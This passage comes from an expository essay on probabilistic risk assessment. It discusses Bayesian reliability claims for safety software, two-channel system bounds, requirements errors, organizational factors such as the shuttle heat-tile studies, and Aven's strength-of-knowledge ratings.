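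The probability that a program is faultless is also useful for assessing systems with long lives, because a program without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. To be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 demands without failing, an assessor would normally have to show a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand. A 90% probability that the program is faultless gives the same assurance. Strigini and Povyakalo combine this idea with operating experience. If assessors give a car's safety system an even chance of being faultless, and the whole fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is above 80% even under the worst prior.

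The paper suggests basing the even chance, or the 90%, on earlier products from the same developer, or on the share of faults that the checking methods usually catch. It acknowledges that this is difficult, because nobody can be certain that an earlier product was faultless, only that it ran for a long time without showing a fault, and the current product may differ from its predecessors. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it offers no protection if the one probability the assessor supplies is too high.

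### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers often protect against design flaws by installing two systems of different design, either of which can make the plant safe. Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the systems fail independently. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would together fail once in a million. But Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight ran one of the best-known experiments showing that separately written programs do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail too.

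Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for a special case. Channel A is complex and will presumably fail sometimes. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. They assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, then, learning that A has failed on a hard demand does not change the chance that B is imperfect. So the pair's failure probability is at most

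P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

In practice nobody knows these two probabilities, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system was for, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a separate term, *C*, and assume that both channels are useless if the doubts prove justified. The bound becomes roughly *C* plus the product of the two probabilities. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for a failure of A and 1 in 100 for an imperfection in B, which gives about 2 in 100,000 for the whole system. They chose the 1 in 100 to be cautious because, they say, assessors have no experience of judging imperfection.

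Better engineering of the channels soon stops helping. If an assessor could justify a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each channel, the product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

### When the requirements are wrong

Most of Leveson's case concerns *C*. In her reactor example, the computer sounded the alarm and held the cooling water at a low rate, exactly as instructed. Testers who checked it against those instructions would have recorded a success. More tests of the same kind would have produced more successes, but none would have been evidence that the instructions were safe.

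Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. Evidence supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false, and a program built to bad requirements passes tests based on those requirements just as reliably as one built to good requirements. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that the requirements contain a mistake that the tests cannot reveal and that would cause a failure on one real demand in 100. After 4,602 successes the chance is still 5%. The assessor can therefore be only about 94% sure, not 99%, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and further tests cannot raise that above 95%. The possible mistake adds 0.0005 to the expected failure probability, more than twice as much as all the flaws the tests could have revealed.

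Mathematical proof has the same limit, since it shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right. In the Bayesian work, Strigini and Povyakalo count as a fault anything that makes the system violate its safety requirements in use, whatever the contract specified. Littlewood and Rushby likewise define perfection by what the critical requirements should have been, and they observe that critical software generally meets its own specification while the faults often lie in the requirements. Their probabilities therefore cover the flaws that worry Leveson, but they have little evidence about those flaws. The value of 1 in 100,000 for *C* is based on British nuclear guidance, which recommends that assessors claim nothing better for faults common to several channels. It is sensible to cap such claims, but this cap was not derived from data on bad requirements. An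 assessor who thought 1 in 1,000 more realistic would get a total of about 1 in 1,000, and the quality of the two channels would hardly affect it.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 came close to an accident of this kind. Two engines stopped because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the system put the one it rated healthier in command. Both had known faults, and the one in command could not transmit anything. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its readings only if both control computers had failed. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health had disabled both the pumping and the alarm. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

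A defender can answer that *C* need not stay a guess. Independent reviewers can examine the requirements, and an assessor who has carried out an STPA and corrected the problems it found has good reason to lower *C*, though how far is again a matter of judgment. Operating experience is stronger evidence, because an accident in service counts as a failure whether or not the requirements covered it. But this evidence accumulates only once people are exposed to the danger, and it becomes weaker when the software or its use changes.

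### Warnings about the inputs

Some of the sharpest warnings about these methods have come from people who developed them. In 2001 the magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* ran an article suggesting that Bayesian belief networks could cut the cost of assessing safety software. Such a network is a diagram of linked uncertainties, each with a table giving its probability for every combination of the uncertainties that feed into it. In a 2002 letter, *Search for the Unnecessary*, Courtois, Bloomfield and colleagues, including Littlewood and Strigini, called the claim unfounded and dangerous. They wrote that Bayesian calculation applied to unfounded beliefs "produces unfounded conclusions".

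Two items in the article's example network each depended on seven others. Even if each of the seven could only be true or false, an expert would have to supply probabilities for 128 combinations, and the letter argues that no one could do so believably. It also objects to using a flat distribution wherever evidence is missing, a practice for which statisticians have no agreed justification. That objection does not undermine the 4,602-test calculation, because with so many tests the prior has little effect on the result, but a network filled in mostly from opinion has no comparable data to correct it.

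Developers often present an assurance argument, a structured case that leads from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough, and several groups have proposed a more ambitious use of such numbers, to calculate how much confidence the argument deserves. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), later examined twelve of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, altered them, and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine techniques, they found a case with an implausible result. They could not test the other three this way because they had no suitable example to alter.

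One technique used a Bayesian network to judge a system's safety from evidence that engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. That is a serious failure for anyone who shares Leveson's concern about what analysts leave out. In another technique, when the evidence about one of 21 hazards turned strongly unfavourable, support for the safety claim dropped only from 0.80 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers merged nineteen of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, support fell to 0.08.

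Graydon and Holloway make clear that these results do not count against probability theory. Nor do the results apply to the testing calculation or the two-channel bound, which were not among the twelve techniques. A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not how often. However, the inventors had offered little evidence that the techniques were reliable. Apart from worked examples, the only evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway saw no plausible justification for relying on any of the techniques when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

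Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method designed to avoid such results. Reviewers first look for objections and decide whether the argument is logically sound, and only then assign probabilities to its parts. The method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so in the example above, lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 85% lowers confidence in safety from about 90% to 76.5%. If nobody trusted the list, the reviewers would reject the argument before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also withdraw their earlier formulas from general use, because these gave very low confidence for almost any large argument, whatever its structure.

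The new method eliminates the absurd cases largely by leaving the hardest question to the reviewers. They have to decide, without a number, whether the list of hazards is good enough to accept. If they accept a list that omits a bad requirement, the calculated confidence will be too high.

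## How can a probability be put on an organizational failure?

Defenders of PRA disagree about whether analysts can put numbers on bad management. Apostolakis doubts that QRAs will ever cover the effect of safety culture on crews. He notes that managers of hazardous plants say they put safety first, but experience shows that they do not always do so. Investigators can easily blame a bad safety culture after an accident, but nobody has found reliable signs of one beforehand. QRAs also leave out the ingenuity of crews, who often find unusual ways to contain an accident, so the omissions do not always make a plant look safer than it is.

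Vesely and colleagues agree that PRAs generally do not model management explicitly, but argue that failure rates already include its effects if they come from the plant itself. If managers put off maintenance, for example, pumps break down more often, which raises the failure rate recorded at the plant. Other analysts, including Apostolakis in earlier work, have tried to model management's influence directly.

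### What a plant's records contain

The argument from records works best for a plant that has run for years under much the same management. A new plant has no records, and an old plant's records may predate its current managers. Crawford had also warned that people become complacent and take shortcuts after a long spell without accidents. Vesely and colleagues answer that the PRA's assumptions then no longer hold, and that a good risk management programme checks them, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that the calculated risk applies only while management stays as good as the analysts assumed, and someone still has to judge how likely that is.

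Correct failure rates for single components can also hide the effect of management on several components at once. Suppose two safety valves each fail on an average of one demand in 100 over many years. For nine-tenths of that time the plant is well managed and each valve fails once in 1,000 demands. For the remaining tenth it is badly managed and each valve fails about 91 times in 1,000. An analyst who uses the average and treats the valves as independent expects both to fail on one demand in 10,000. The true figure is about eight in 10,000, and almost all of these double failures happen during the badly managed tenth.

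Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007), in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, takes a related distinction from the engineers Mosleh and Golfeiz. A wrong maintenance procedure can disable every valve of one type at the same time, and conventional common-cause analysis covers such failures. Bad management, by contrast, can raise the failure rates of many different components, which still fail at separate, random times. Records for each component would show the higher rates, but an analyst who averaged them over good and bad years would miss that the rates rose together.

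### From managers to machines

The most direct way to include management is to extend the accident scenario backwards. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) begins with an ordinary PRA of the physical system. It adds the decisions and actions of the people who affect that system, and then the management factors that affect those people, such as incentives, training and staff selection. SAM stands for system, action and management.

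The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a response to a study of shipping risk in Prince William Sound, Alaska, applies this scheme to a ship that loses propulsion and runs aground. The basic PRA needs the probabilities that the engines fail, the crew cannot control the drift, the ship then grounds, and the hull releases a given amount of oil. Poor maintenance makes the engine failure more likely, and an unskilled crew makes the grounding more likely. Maintenance quality and crew skill depend in turn on the time and money the owners allow for maintenance and on how they manage personnel. To put numbers on crew skill, an analyst has to define a scale, estimate how many of the ships visiting the area fall at each point on it, and judge the chance of grounding at each point.

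The Alaskan study had used a simpler method, assuming that human error causes 80% of the risk. The National Academies' text rejects this rule. Anyone who looks far enough back can attribute almost any failure to a human decision, and human error's share of the risk varies widely between systems. The rule may also count a maintenance mistake twice, once as a human error and again as the technical failure it caused.

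An invented example with a single safety check shows what such a model can offer. When a maintenance job comes up, management is under schedule pressure with probability 0.3. Technicians skip the check with probability 0.2 under pressure and 0.02 otherwise. The job leads to a loss with probability 0.01 if they skip the check and 0.001 if they do it. The chance that they skip it is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074,

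and the chance of a loss is

0.074 × 0.01 + 0.926 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00167.

If the company removed the pressure altogether, the chance of a loss would fall by about 29%, to 0.00118. An ordinary PRA that included only the average rate of skipped checks would give the same total risk, but it could not show how much a more relaxed schedule would help.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.2, which in most companies would be somebody's judgment. If technicians under pressure skip the check with probability 0.6 instead, the risk is about 0.00275 and removing the pressure cuts it by about 57%. Suppose the company could spend the same money on better equipment that was sure to cut the risk by 40%. It should buy the equipment if the probability is 0.2 and relax the schedule if it is 0.6. The better choice changes at about 0.31, and two sensible experts could easily give estimates on either side of that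 figure.

The estimate also depends on the structure of the model. Pressure may also make technicians hurry through the checks they do carry out. If hurrying doubles the chance of a loss after a check, from 0.001 to 0.002, removing the pressure cuts the risk by 38% instead of 29%, with the same assumptions about skipped checks.

### Where the modellers get their numbers

Coarse estimates are enough to choose between options that differ greatly. Paté-Cornell (1990), in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, used probabilities to analyse how organizational errors affect the safety of offshore oil platforms. She describes the resulting estimates of benefits as coarse, but for the type of platform she studied, she found that a better design review would cost about a hundredth as much as adding enough steel to achieve the same reliability. Even if she had overestimated the value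 of the review tenfold, it would probably still have been much cheaper than adding steel.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell used theories of how people decide to link management to human action. One model covers workers who weigh the consequences of each option, another covers workers whose rationality is limited, and a third covers workers who follow rules. A fourth covers whether workers succeed in doing what they intended. In the invented example, an analyst might try to derive the 0.2 from what a technician gains by finishing on time and risks by skipping a check. Murphy and Paté-Cornell illustrated the method with a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi objects that the surrounding climate and culture shape what people do more than rational decisions and written policies do.

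In *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*, Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) worked instead from the procedures of a nuclear plant. A work process is a standard sequence of tasks, such as planning, carrying out and checking a repair. The analysts examine how organizational factors affect each process, and then revise the probabilities of the plant's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any one of them were removed. If the same maintenance department looks after two pumps in a cut set, the revised probability can reflect the chance that one weakness in the department affects both.

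According to Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi, the model uses 20 organizational factors, including communication, training and time urgency, which its developers suggested measuring through surveys, behaviour checklists, interviews and expert judgment. Davoudian and colleagues demonstrated the method on one cut set and tested how much organizational improvements would change the result. When Apostolakis expressed his doubts nine years later, he knew the difficulties from his own work as one of the developers.

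Incident reports offer firmer data for some steps. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a study of anaesthesia that used anonymous reports from Australian doctors. The first 1,000 reports included 80 cases in which a breathing circuit had come apart. The researchers estimated that doctors reported 10% of such events, and calculated a probability of about seven in 10,000 operations. Their model then linked management rules, such as limits on hours of duty, to the anaesthetist's fatigue, and fatigue to the danger for the patient. The probability of a circuit coming apart is based on real events, but it would double if doctors had reported only one case in twenty.

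Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi reviewed the main models of this kind and concluded that none came with an adequate discussion of how to measure its organizational factors. One relied entirely on expert judgment, and others combined it with historical data. This criticism is more damaging than any complaint about the mathematics because, as the invented example shows, one judged number can easily reverse the advice.

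A further difficulty is that experts who work for an overconfident organization may pass its overconfidence on to the assessment meant to detect it. Before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA required its risk analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that these experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 per flight, without any formal analysis of the system.

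### The shuttle's heat tiles

The best-known real application concerns the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat on its return to Earth. After *Challenger*, NASA funded a study by Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck, who used records from the first 33 flights. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) divides the shuttle's surface into zones. For each zone, it estimates the probabilities that a tile would come off because of flying debris or a weak bond, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through the exposed skin, and that the burn would destroy a critical system beneath.

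They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and some of the most critical were not in the hottest places. They estimated the chance that tile failure would destroy the shuttle at about one in 1,000 per flight, roughly a tenth of the total risk of losing it. They calculated that NASA could cut the tile risk by about 70% by inspecting the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation that might break off and hit them.

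Conversations with technicians at Kennedy Space Center revealed some of the organizational causes. The technicians earned slightly less than machinists, so experienced people tended to move to other jobs. They were also under heavy pressure to finish in time for the next flight, and at least one had spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond. Maintenance staff had found a few tiles with very poor bonds. Such tiles could pass the standard pull test and still come off when debris hit them.

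The published figures describe weak bonds and debris, which the analysts could partly measure. The findings about pay and haste came from interviews and explained why bonds might be weak. The analysts could therefore estimate how much the risk would fall with better maintenance, without putting a probability on NASA's safety culture. Like Vesely and colleagues, they looked for the effects of management in physical data, but they also investigated the causes. The analysis was also useful to managers, who could raise wages or start their inspections with the tiles that mattered most.

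According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), officials told Paté-Cornell that Marshall Space Flight Center reinforced the attachment of the foam on the external tank, while Johnson Space Center decided that the report gave no reason to change its maintenance procedures. The division of work was part of the problem, because foam from a tank that one centre managed could damage tiles that another centre maintained. An analysis confined to either centre would have missed the danger.

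Paté-Cornell also reports that NASA thought the estimate of the tile risk was too high, because several more flights had taken place without the loss of a tile, and asked a contractor to repeat the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about one in 1,000. An estimate based on so few events can change threefold within a few flights. Weak bonds were a better basis because they were more common and showed the danger earlier, although Paté-Cornell was defending her own study.

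On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return, after foam from the tank had struck its left wing at launch. The next day NASA had to ask Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own. She regards the accident as proof that her recommendations were worth following. It bears out her warning about the foam, but the foam seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the edge of the wing, which she had mostly not examined. A single accident also could not confirm an estimate of one in 1,000.

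The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described intense schedule pressure before the flight, which it traced to an artificial deadline for delivering a section of the International Space Station. An analyst could not have estimated the probability of such pressure from maps of damaged tiles, because it depended on senior managers' plans, which could change within months.

### Organizations that change

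Leveson's point that organizations drift towards danger, leaving early risk estimates out of date, applies to most of these models. She also objects that the parts of an organization influence each other in loops, whereas a chain such as SAM runs in one direction, from management to action to accident. For instance, schedule pressure leads to skipped checks, but managers may also decide that the schedule is reasonable after a run of skipped checks without an accident. She considers the matter important because organizational factors contribute to almost all accidents, as *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) maintains.

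In the invented example, if the probability that technicians under pressure skip the check gradually rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the risk rises by about 65%. The assessment still gives the old figure unless someone revises it.

Some modellers have accepted the point and changed their methods. Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009), in *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, combined four techniques in a study of airline maintenance. Event sequence diagrams and fault trees describe how an aircraft accident could develop from technical failures. A Bayesian network links those failures to the quality of maintenance. This network cannot contain loops, so they added system dynamics to simulate how quantities such as staff numbers, experience and management's commitment to safety influence each other from year to year.

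Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi had set out an early version in her dissertation. In her simulation, when technicians make more errors, managers eventually respond by paying more attention to safety. Technicians then take more care and make fewer errors, so managers lose interest and errors rise again. In one run, about seven years of low error rates lead managers to neglect safety, and errors later reach higher peaks than before. Money problems also distract managers from safety, and the incidents that follow drive away customers and make the finances worse.

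This closely resembles the drift that Leveson describes, and it shows that a quantitative model can contain feedback. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi regards STAMP as part of the same movement towards dynamic models, but unlike Leveson, she sees no need to describe the whole system in terms of control. She thinks chains of events already represent the technical side well, so analysts can model the social side with loops and connect it to an existing PRA. Leveson would dispute the premise, because such chains can leave out design errors, but the proposal resolves her complaint that loops do not fit.

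Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's work does less to show that its numbers are right. She adapted the equations for commitment to safety from a simulation of a Canadian mining disaster. Her method for estimating technicians' errors comes from the nuclear industry and, she notes, requires a great deal of judgment. She assumed the figures for how fast an airline's finances improve or worsen. The cycles of care and neglect therefore follow largely from what she put into the model, and are not evidence that airlines behave this way.

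In her simulation of 15 years, the total accident risk varied by only about half of one percent, between about 1.0055 and 1.011 in 100 million. The example included the organization's effect on technicians but not on tools, procedures or flight crews. She therefore concludes only that the risk changes, not how large it is. A regulator could not use such a figure to decide whether a particular airline was safe, but the model might help managers see that several quiet years can be a reason for more vigilance.

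A dynamic model also needs fresh data to follow a real organization. Marais (2005), in an MIT dissertation, argues for monitoring risk continuously throughout a system's life, with people from every level of the organization taking part. She includes accurate risk analysis covering technical, human and organizational factors, so continuous monitoring need not replace estimating risk.

Organizational hazards are easier to quantify than a hidden design flaw, because many of the steps that lead to an accident happen often enough to count. In the invented example, a loss occurs only once in several hundred jobs, too seldom to reveal a gradual change. But if technicians under pressure become three times as likely to skip the check, skipped checks rise from about seven to about 19 in every 100 jobs. Inspectors could detect that rise within a few hundred jobs, if technicians do not sign for checks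 they never made. The analysts could then replace the disputed 0.2 with a measured rate.

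## What do risk scientists add to the bare probability?

Two safety managers might each report that technicians skip one maintenance check in ten. One has inspected 500 jobs, and the other has asked a supervisor. Terje Aven, a professor of risk science in Norway, and his co-authors think that a risk assessment must show this difference to the people who use it. Unlike Leveson, they accept degrees of belief. But they disagree with analysts who report only probabilities. They hold that there is more to risk than probability, because every probability depends on background knowledge that may be weak or wrong.

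### A definition of risk without probability

Kaplan and Garrick built probability into their definition of risk. Flage and colleagues, who include Aven, define risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about what they will be. They use probability only when describing the risk, and they write that description as (C′, Q, K). C′ stands for the consequences the analysts chose to study, such as the number of deaths. Q is a measure of uncertainty, usually probability, and K is the background knowledge on which C′ and Q are based.

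On this definition, an activity can carry risks that are missing from its description. The Air Force tank was dangerous because its indicator lights could mislead the operator, whatever number the assessors had calculated for the two valves.

Flage and colleagues argue that a general definition of risk cannot mention probability. If probability meant degrees of belief, the definition would exclude other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as possibility theory. If it meant frequencies, the definition would exclude events that happen only once. This argument will not persuade a committed Bayesian, because it assumes that the definition should allow for those other ways of expressing uncertainty. The case for reporting K, the background knowledge behind a probability, is stronger and does not depend on how risk is defined.

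Risk scientists write the probability of an event A as P(A|K), the probability of A given the assessor's knowledge K. When that knowledge is poor, Flage and colleagues recommend that analysts still give an exact probability, but also state explicitly what knowledge it is based on.

### Rating the strength of knowledge

Flage and Aven (2009), in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, proposed a simple way to rate that knowledge. It has four criteria:

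| | Weak if any of these is true | Strong if all of these are true |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | They simplify a great deal | They are very reasonable |
| Data | There are none, or they are unreliable | There are many, and they are reliable |
| Experts | They disagree | They broadly agree |
| Understanding | It is poor, and models are missing or predict badly | It is good, and models predict accurately enough |

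Anything in between is rated medium. The rating describes the available knowledge, not the analysts' competence or, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out, the overall quality of an assessment. It is meant to help people outside the team decide, for example, whether to gather more data before going ahead.

A new design has no operating data, so by these rules knowledge about it usually counts as weak. That rating is accurate for most of the hazards that worry Leveson, but if nearly all of them receive it, a manager cannot use it to choose between them.

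A finer method scores each assumption separately. An assumption is critical if the knowledge supporting it is weak and the risk would rise a lot if it were false. In an example from Flage and colleagues, analysts studying a process plant assume that leaking gas will ignite at once. They should also consider what would happen if it ignited after 30 seconds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak causes 0.2 deaths on average if the gas ignites at once, but three if it has time to spread. If nobody has good evidence about ignition times, the assumption is critical. The analysts can then try to remove it. If they judge that one leak in ten will ignite late, the expected number of deaths is

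0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48,

more than twice the original estimate. The result no longer depends on immediate ignition, but it does depend on the judgment of one in ten. Flage and colleagues accept that analysts can never remove every such condition. Any probability will still depend on the data and on the current understanding of the phenomena.

Analysts can report the ratings in several ways. One proposal, from a paper selected for the Society for Risk Analysis's *ARMSG Best of list April 2019* (2019), keeps the risk matrix but adds judgments of the strength of knowledge and a ranking of the assumptions. Leveson would instead replace the likelihood column with a rating of the available controls.

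Aven also recommends describing risk in plain sentences. In one example from a University of Stavanger podcast, analysts judge a scenario to have a probability below 1%, based on relatively weak evidence. They then set out that evidence and the assumptions most open to question. Another example is a prediction of between 100 and 10,000 deaths, with rather high likelihood and moderately strong knowledge. He thinks numbers can be useful even when uncertainty is large, but that a rough statement in words is often enough.

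Aven's reporting gives the manager no rule for combining the probability with the strength-of-knowledge rating. Suppose one hazard has a probability of 0.01 with strong knowledge, another, equally harmful, has a probability of 0.005 with weak knowledge, and there is money to fix only one. A manager who fixes the less probable hazard is acting as if its probability were above 0.01, and a Bayesian would ask why the analyst did not report that higher probability. The reporting is more useful if the manager can wait, because the weak rating shows where an investigation is most likely to change the estimate.

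### Two assessors who both say 0.01

Bayesians can also reply that a separate rating is unnecessary, since a full probability distribution already contains the information. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both assign a probability of 0.01 to a certain type of valve sticking on the next demand. The newcomer's belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in 100 trials, and the veteran's to having seen 100 failures in 10,000. In Lindley's notation, their probabilities are 1/100 and 100/10,000.

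The valve is then called on once, and it sticks. Each assessor adds one failure and one trial. The newcomer's probability rises to 2/101, or about 0.020, while the veteran's rises only to 101/10,001, or about 0.0101.

The two assessors already differed before the valve stuck. Each had a distribution over the valve's long-run failure rate, and both distributions had an average of 0.01. The newcomer was 90% sure that the rate was between about 0.0005 and 0.03, while the veteran was 90% sure that it was between about 0.0084 and 0.0117.

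The distributions also matter for later calculations. Suppose a tank has two valves of this type, and their failures are connected only by the unknown rate they share. For the newcomer, one valve sticking is strong evidence that the rate is high, which raises the probability that the other sticks to about 0.020. The probability that both stick is therefore 0.01 × 0.020, or about 0.0002. For the veteran it is about 0.0001. An analyst who knew only that both assessors had said 0.01 would calculate 0.0001 in either case, which is half the correct figure for the newcomer.

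A decision-maker who sees the whole distributions can tell which assessor knows more and calculate what the difference means for the plant. The distributions are a better guide than the words "weak" and "strong" wherever analysts can count comparable trials. But the Bayesian approach loses some simplicity because, as Flage and colleagues observe, Lindley's notation requires the assessor to supply two numbers, just as a range does.

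### When the assumptions are wrong

Aven answers that an assumption may be false, and a distribution that takes it for granted does not reflect that possibility. Suppose both assessors learned about the valve on a test bench that used clean water. The fluid in the plant leaves deposits, and there the valve sticks one time in five. After 50 demands in the plant and ten failures, the newcomer's probability is 11/150, or about 0.07, and the veteran's is 110/10,050, or about 0.011. The veteran learns more slowly because he or she has more evidence from the wrong conditions. A sensible engineer would stop trusting the bench tests long before the fiftieth demand, but would have to go beyond the original calculation to do so.

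A Bayesian can repair the calculation by including the doubt from the beginning. Suppose the veteran had allowed a 5% chance that the bench tests were misleading and that the valve would stick one time in five in the plant. The starting probability would have been

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195.

A single failure would then have raised the chance that the tests were misleading from 5% to about 51%. Littlewood and Rushby's term for doubts shared by two channels works similarly.

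This repair works for any assumption that someone has noticed and questioned, which counts against Aven's statement in the podcast that the risk of an assumption turning out wrong "cannot be quantified". Assumptions nobody has noticed would have to go into something like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and a decision-maker would need to know how little evidence supports that category's probability. Aven (2020) is more moderate in *Bayesian analysis*, calling the Bayesian approach an important pillar of risk assessment that also has weaknesses and limitations.

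The problem persists even when analysts adopt Aven's scheme. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), a recent application, describes how crewless ships can choose routes that avoid collisions and grounding. Its risk description lists hazardous events, levels of severity, probabilities and background knowledge. A Bayesian network calculates the probabilities, and the background knowledge includes the network's structure and the judgments behind its probability tables. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the network does not express the uncertainty in this knowledge. Including this knowledge in the description reminds readers that the probabilities are conditional on it, but does not make them more reliable.

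Strength-of-knowledge ratings have a similar gap, because analysts cannot rate their evidence for an assumption they do not know they have made. The assessors of the Air Force tank may never have written down the assumption that the lights showed the valve's true position. If they had, a reviewer could have seen that the estimate depended heavily on it and asked for the wiring diagram.

### What STAMP needs besides scenarios

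STPA is well suited to finding such assumptions because its analysts ask what feedback each controller receives and how that feedback could be wrong. This is consistent with Bjerga and colleagues' finding that STAMP may reduce surprises. The other method they examined was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to produce an accident.

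An invented case shows why they thought both methods need supplementing. An STPA identifies two scenarios that would do equal harm and have equally weak controls, and the company can afford to deal with only one this year. One arises when a sensor fails, which happens every month, and the other arises only in a once-a-century storm. Leveson's rating of controls would rate the two equally, but almost everyone would deal with the sensor first. That choice requires a judgment of likelihood, though not a precise one.

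Some of the same researchers have since combined FRAM or STPA with other methods. The University of Stavanger's *Terje Aven* page lists a 2018 paper, with Kjartan Bjørnsen and Anders Jensen, on using qualitative risk assessments together with FRAM. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025), a study of hydrogen-powered trains, combines STPA with structural causal models, which represent how causes produce effects and let analysts ask what would have happened if a cause had been different. Enrico Zio worked on both this study and the 2016 paper. The train study uses STPA to supply scenarios for further analysis, and Leveson's objections to likelihood estimates do not rule out that use.

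In *A risk interpretation of sociotechnical safety perspectives*, Aven and Ylönen (2018) examine three ideas from the broader school of thought that studies people, organizations and technology as one system: managing safety requires knowledge from many disciplines, nobody can fully predict or control a complex system, and organizations therefore need robustness and resilience as well as risk analysis. Most earlier attempts to relate these ideas to risk had assumed traditional probabilistic assessment. If risk is whatever such an assessment calculates, the unpredictability of complex systems is a reason to look beyond risk. Aven and Ylönen make uncertainty a main component of risk, so unpredictability becomes part of what risk analysts should describe. They conclude that the risk field, understood this way, can support the sociotechnical perspectives and add to their methods.

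Part of this agreement comes from redefining "risk". Leveson objected to likelihood estimates, and a wider definition of risk does not improve them, though it does make her objection harder to treat as a case against risk analysis in general. Antonsen, Aven and Haavik (2025) write in *Reflections on Research Risk Science and Risk Science* that many people who work on safety see the risk field as narrow and concerned mainly with assessments and numbers, whereas it now also covers how people perceive, communicate and manage risk.

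The wider view of risk can help with organizational hazards even without a calculation. In *How the risk science can help us establish a good safety culture*, Aven and Ylönen argue that risk science provides reference points for the beliefs, norms and practices a good safety culture should have. Because they do not start from the probability that a company's culture is bad, they avoid the measurement problem that troubled Apostolakis, but a company would still have to find out whether its staff follow those norms.

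### The dispute between Hollnagel and Leveson

In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) joins a dispute in which Leveson's main opponent is Hollnagel, who is not a defender of PRA. Hollnagel calls the effort to stop things going wrong Safety-I, and thinks it mostly reacts to past accidents. He proposes Safety-II, which concentrates on how things go right. Leveson replied in 2020 that his Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her own approach, Safety-III, uses systems theory to design safety in from the start.

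Aven agrees with Leveson about the purpose of safety work. In the podcast, he repeats her question of whether it is more important for passengers to enjoy a flight than for the plane not to crash. He sees some value in studying success but, like her, thinks too much attention to it could divert resources from preventing accidents.

Aven thinks the debate neglects risk. The 2022 paper argues that the concepts and methods of risk analysis help people understand all three approaches, judge when each is suitable and apply them. Aven also maintains that an adequate definition of safety must consider how severe undesirable events would be and how uncertain people are about them. A plant with no accidents may have been safe or merely lucky, and its record alone may not show which.

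The same reasoning applies to resilience, the ability to keep working or recover after a disturbance. Aven grants that an engineer can add a backup system without assessing any particular event. But a company that can afford only some of the possible backups has to compare them. He thinks it can do this by making crude judgments of likelihood, rating the knowledge behind them and identifying the most important assumptions, without calculating a total risk.

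## Does the value of probabilistic risk assessment lie in the process?

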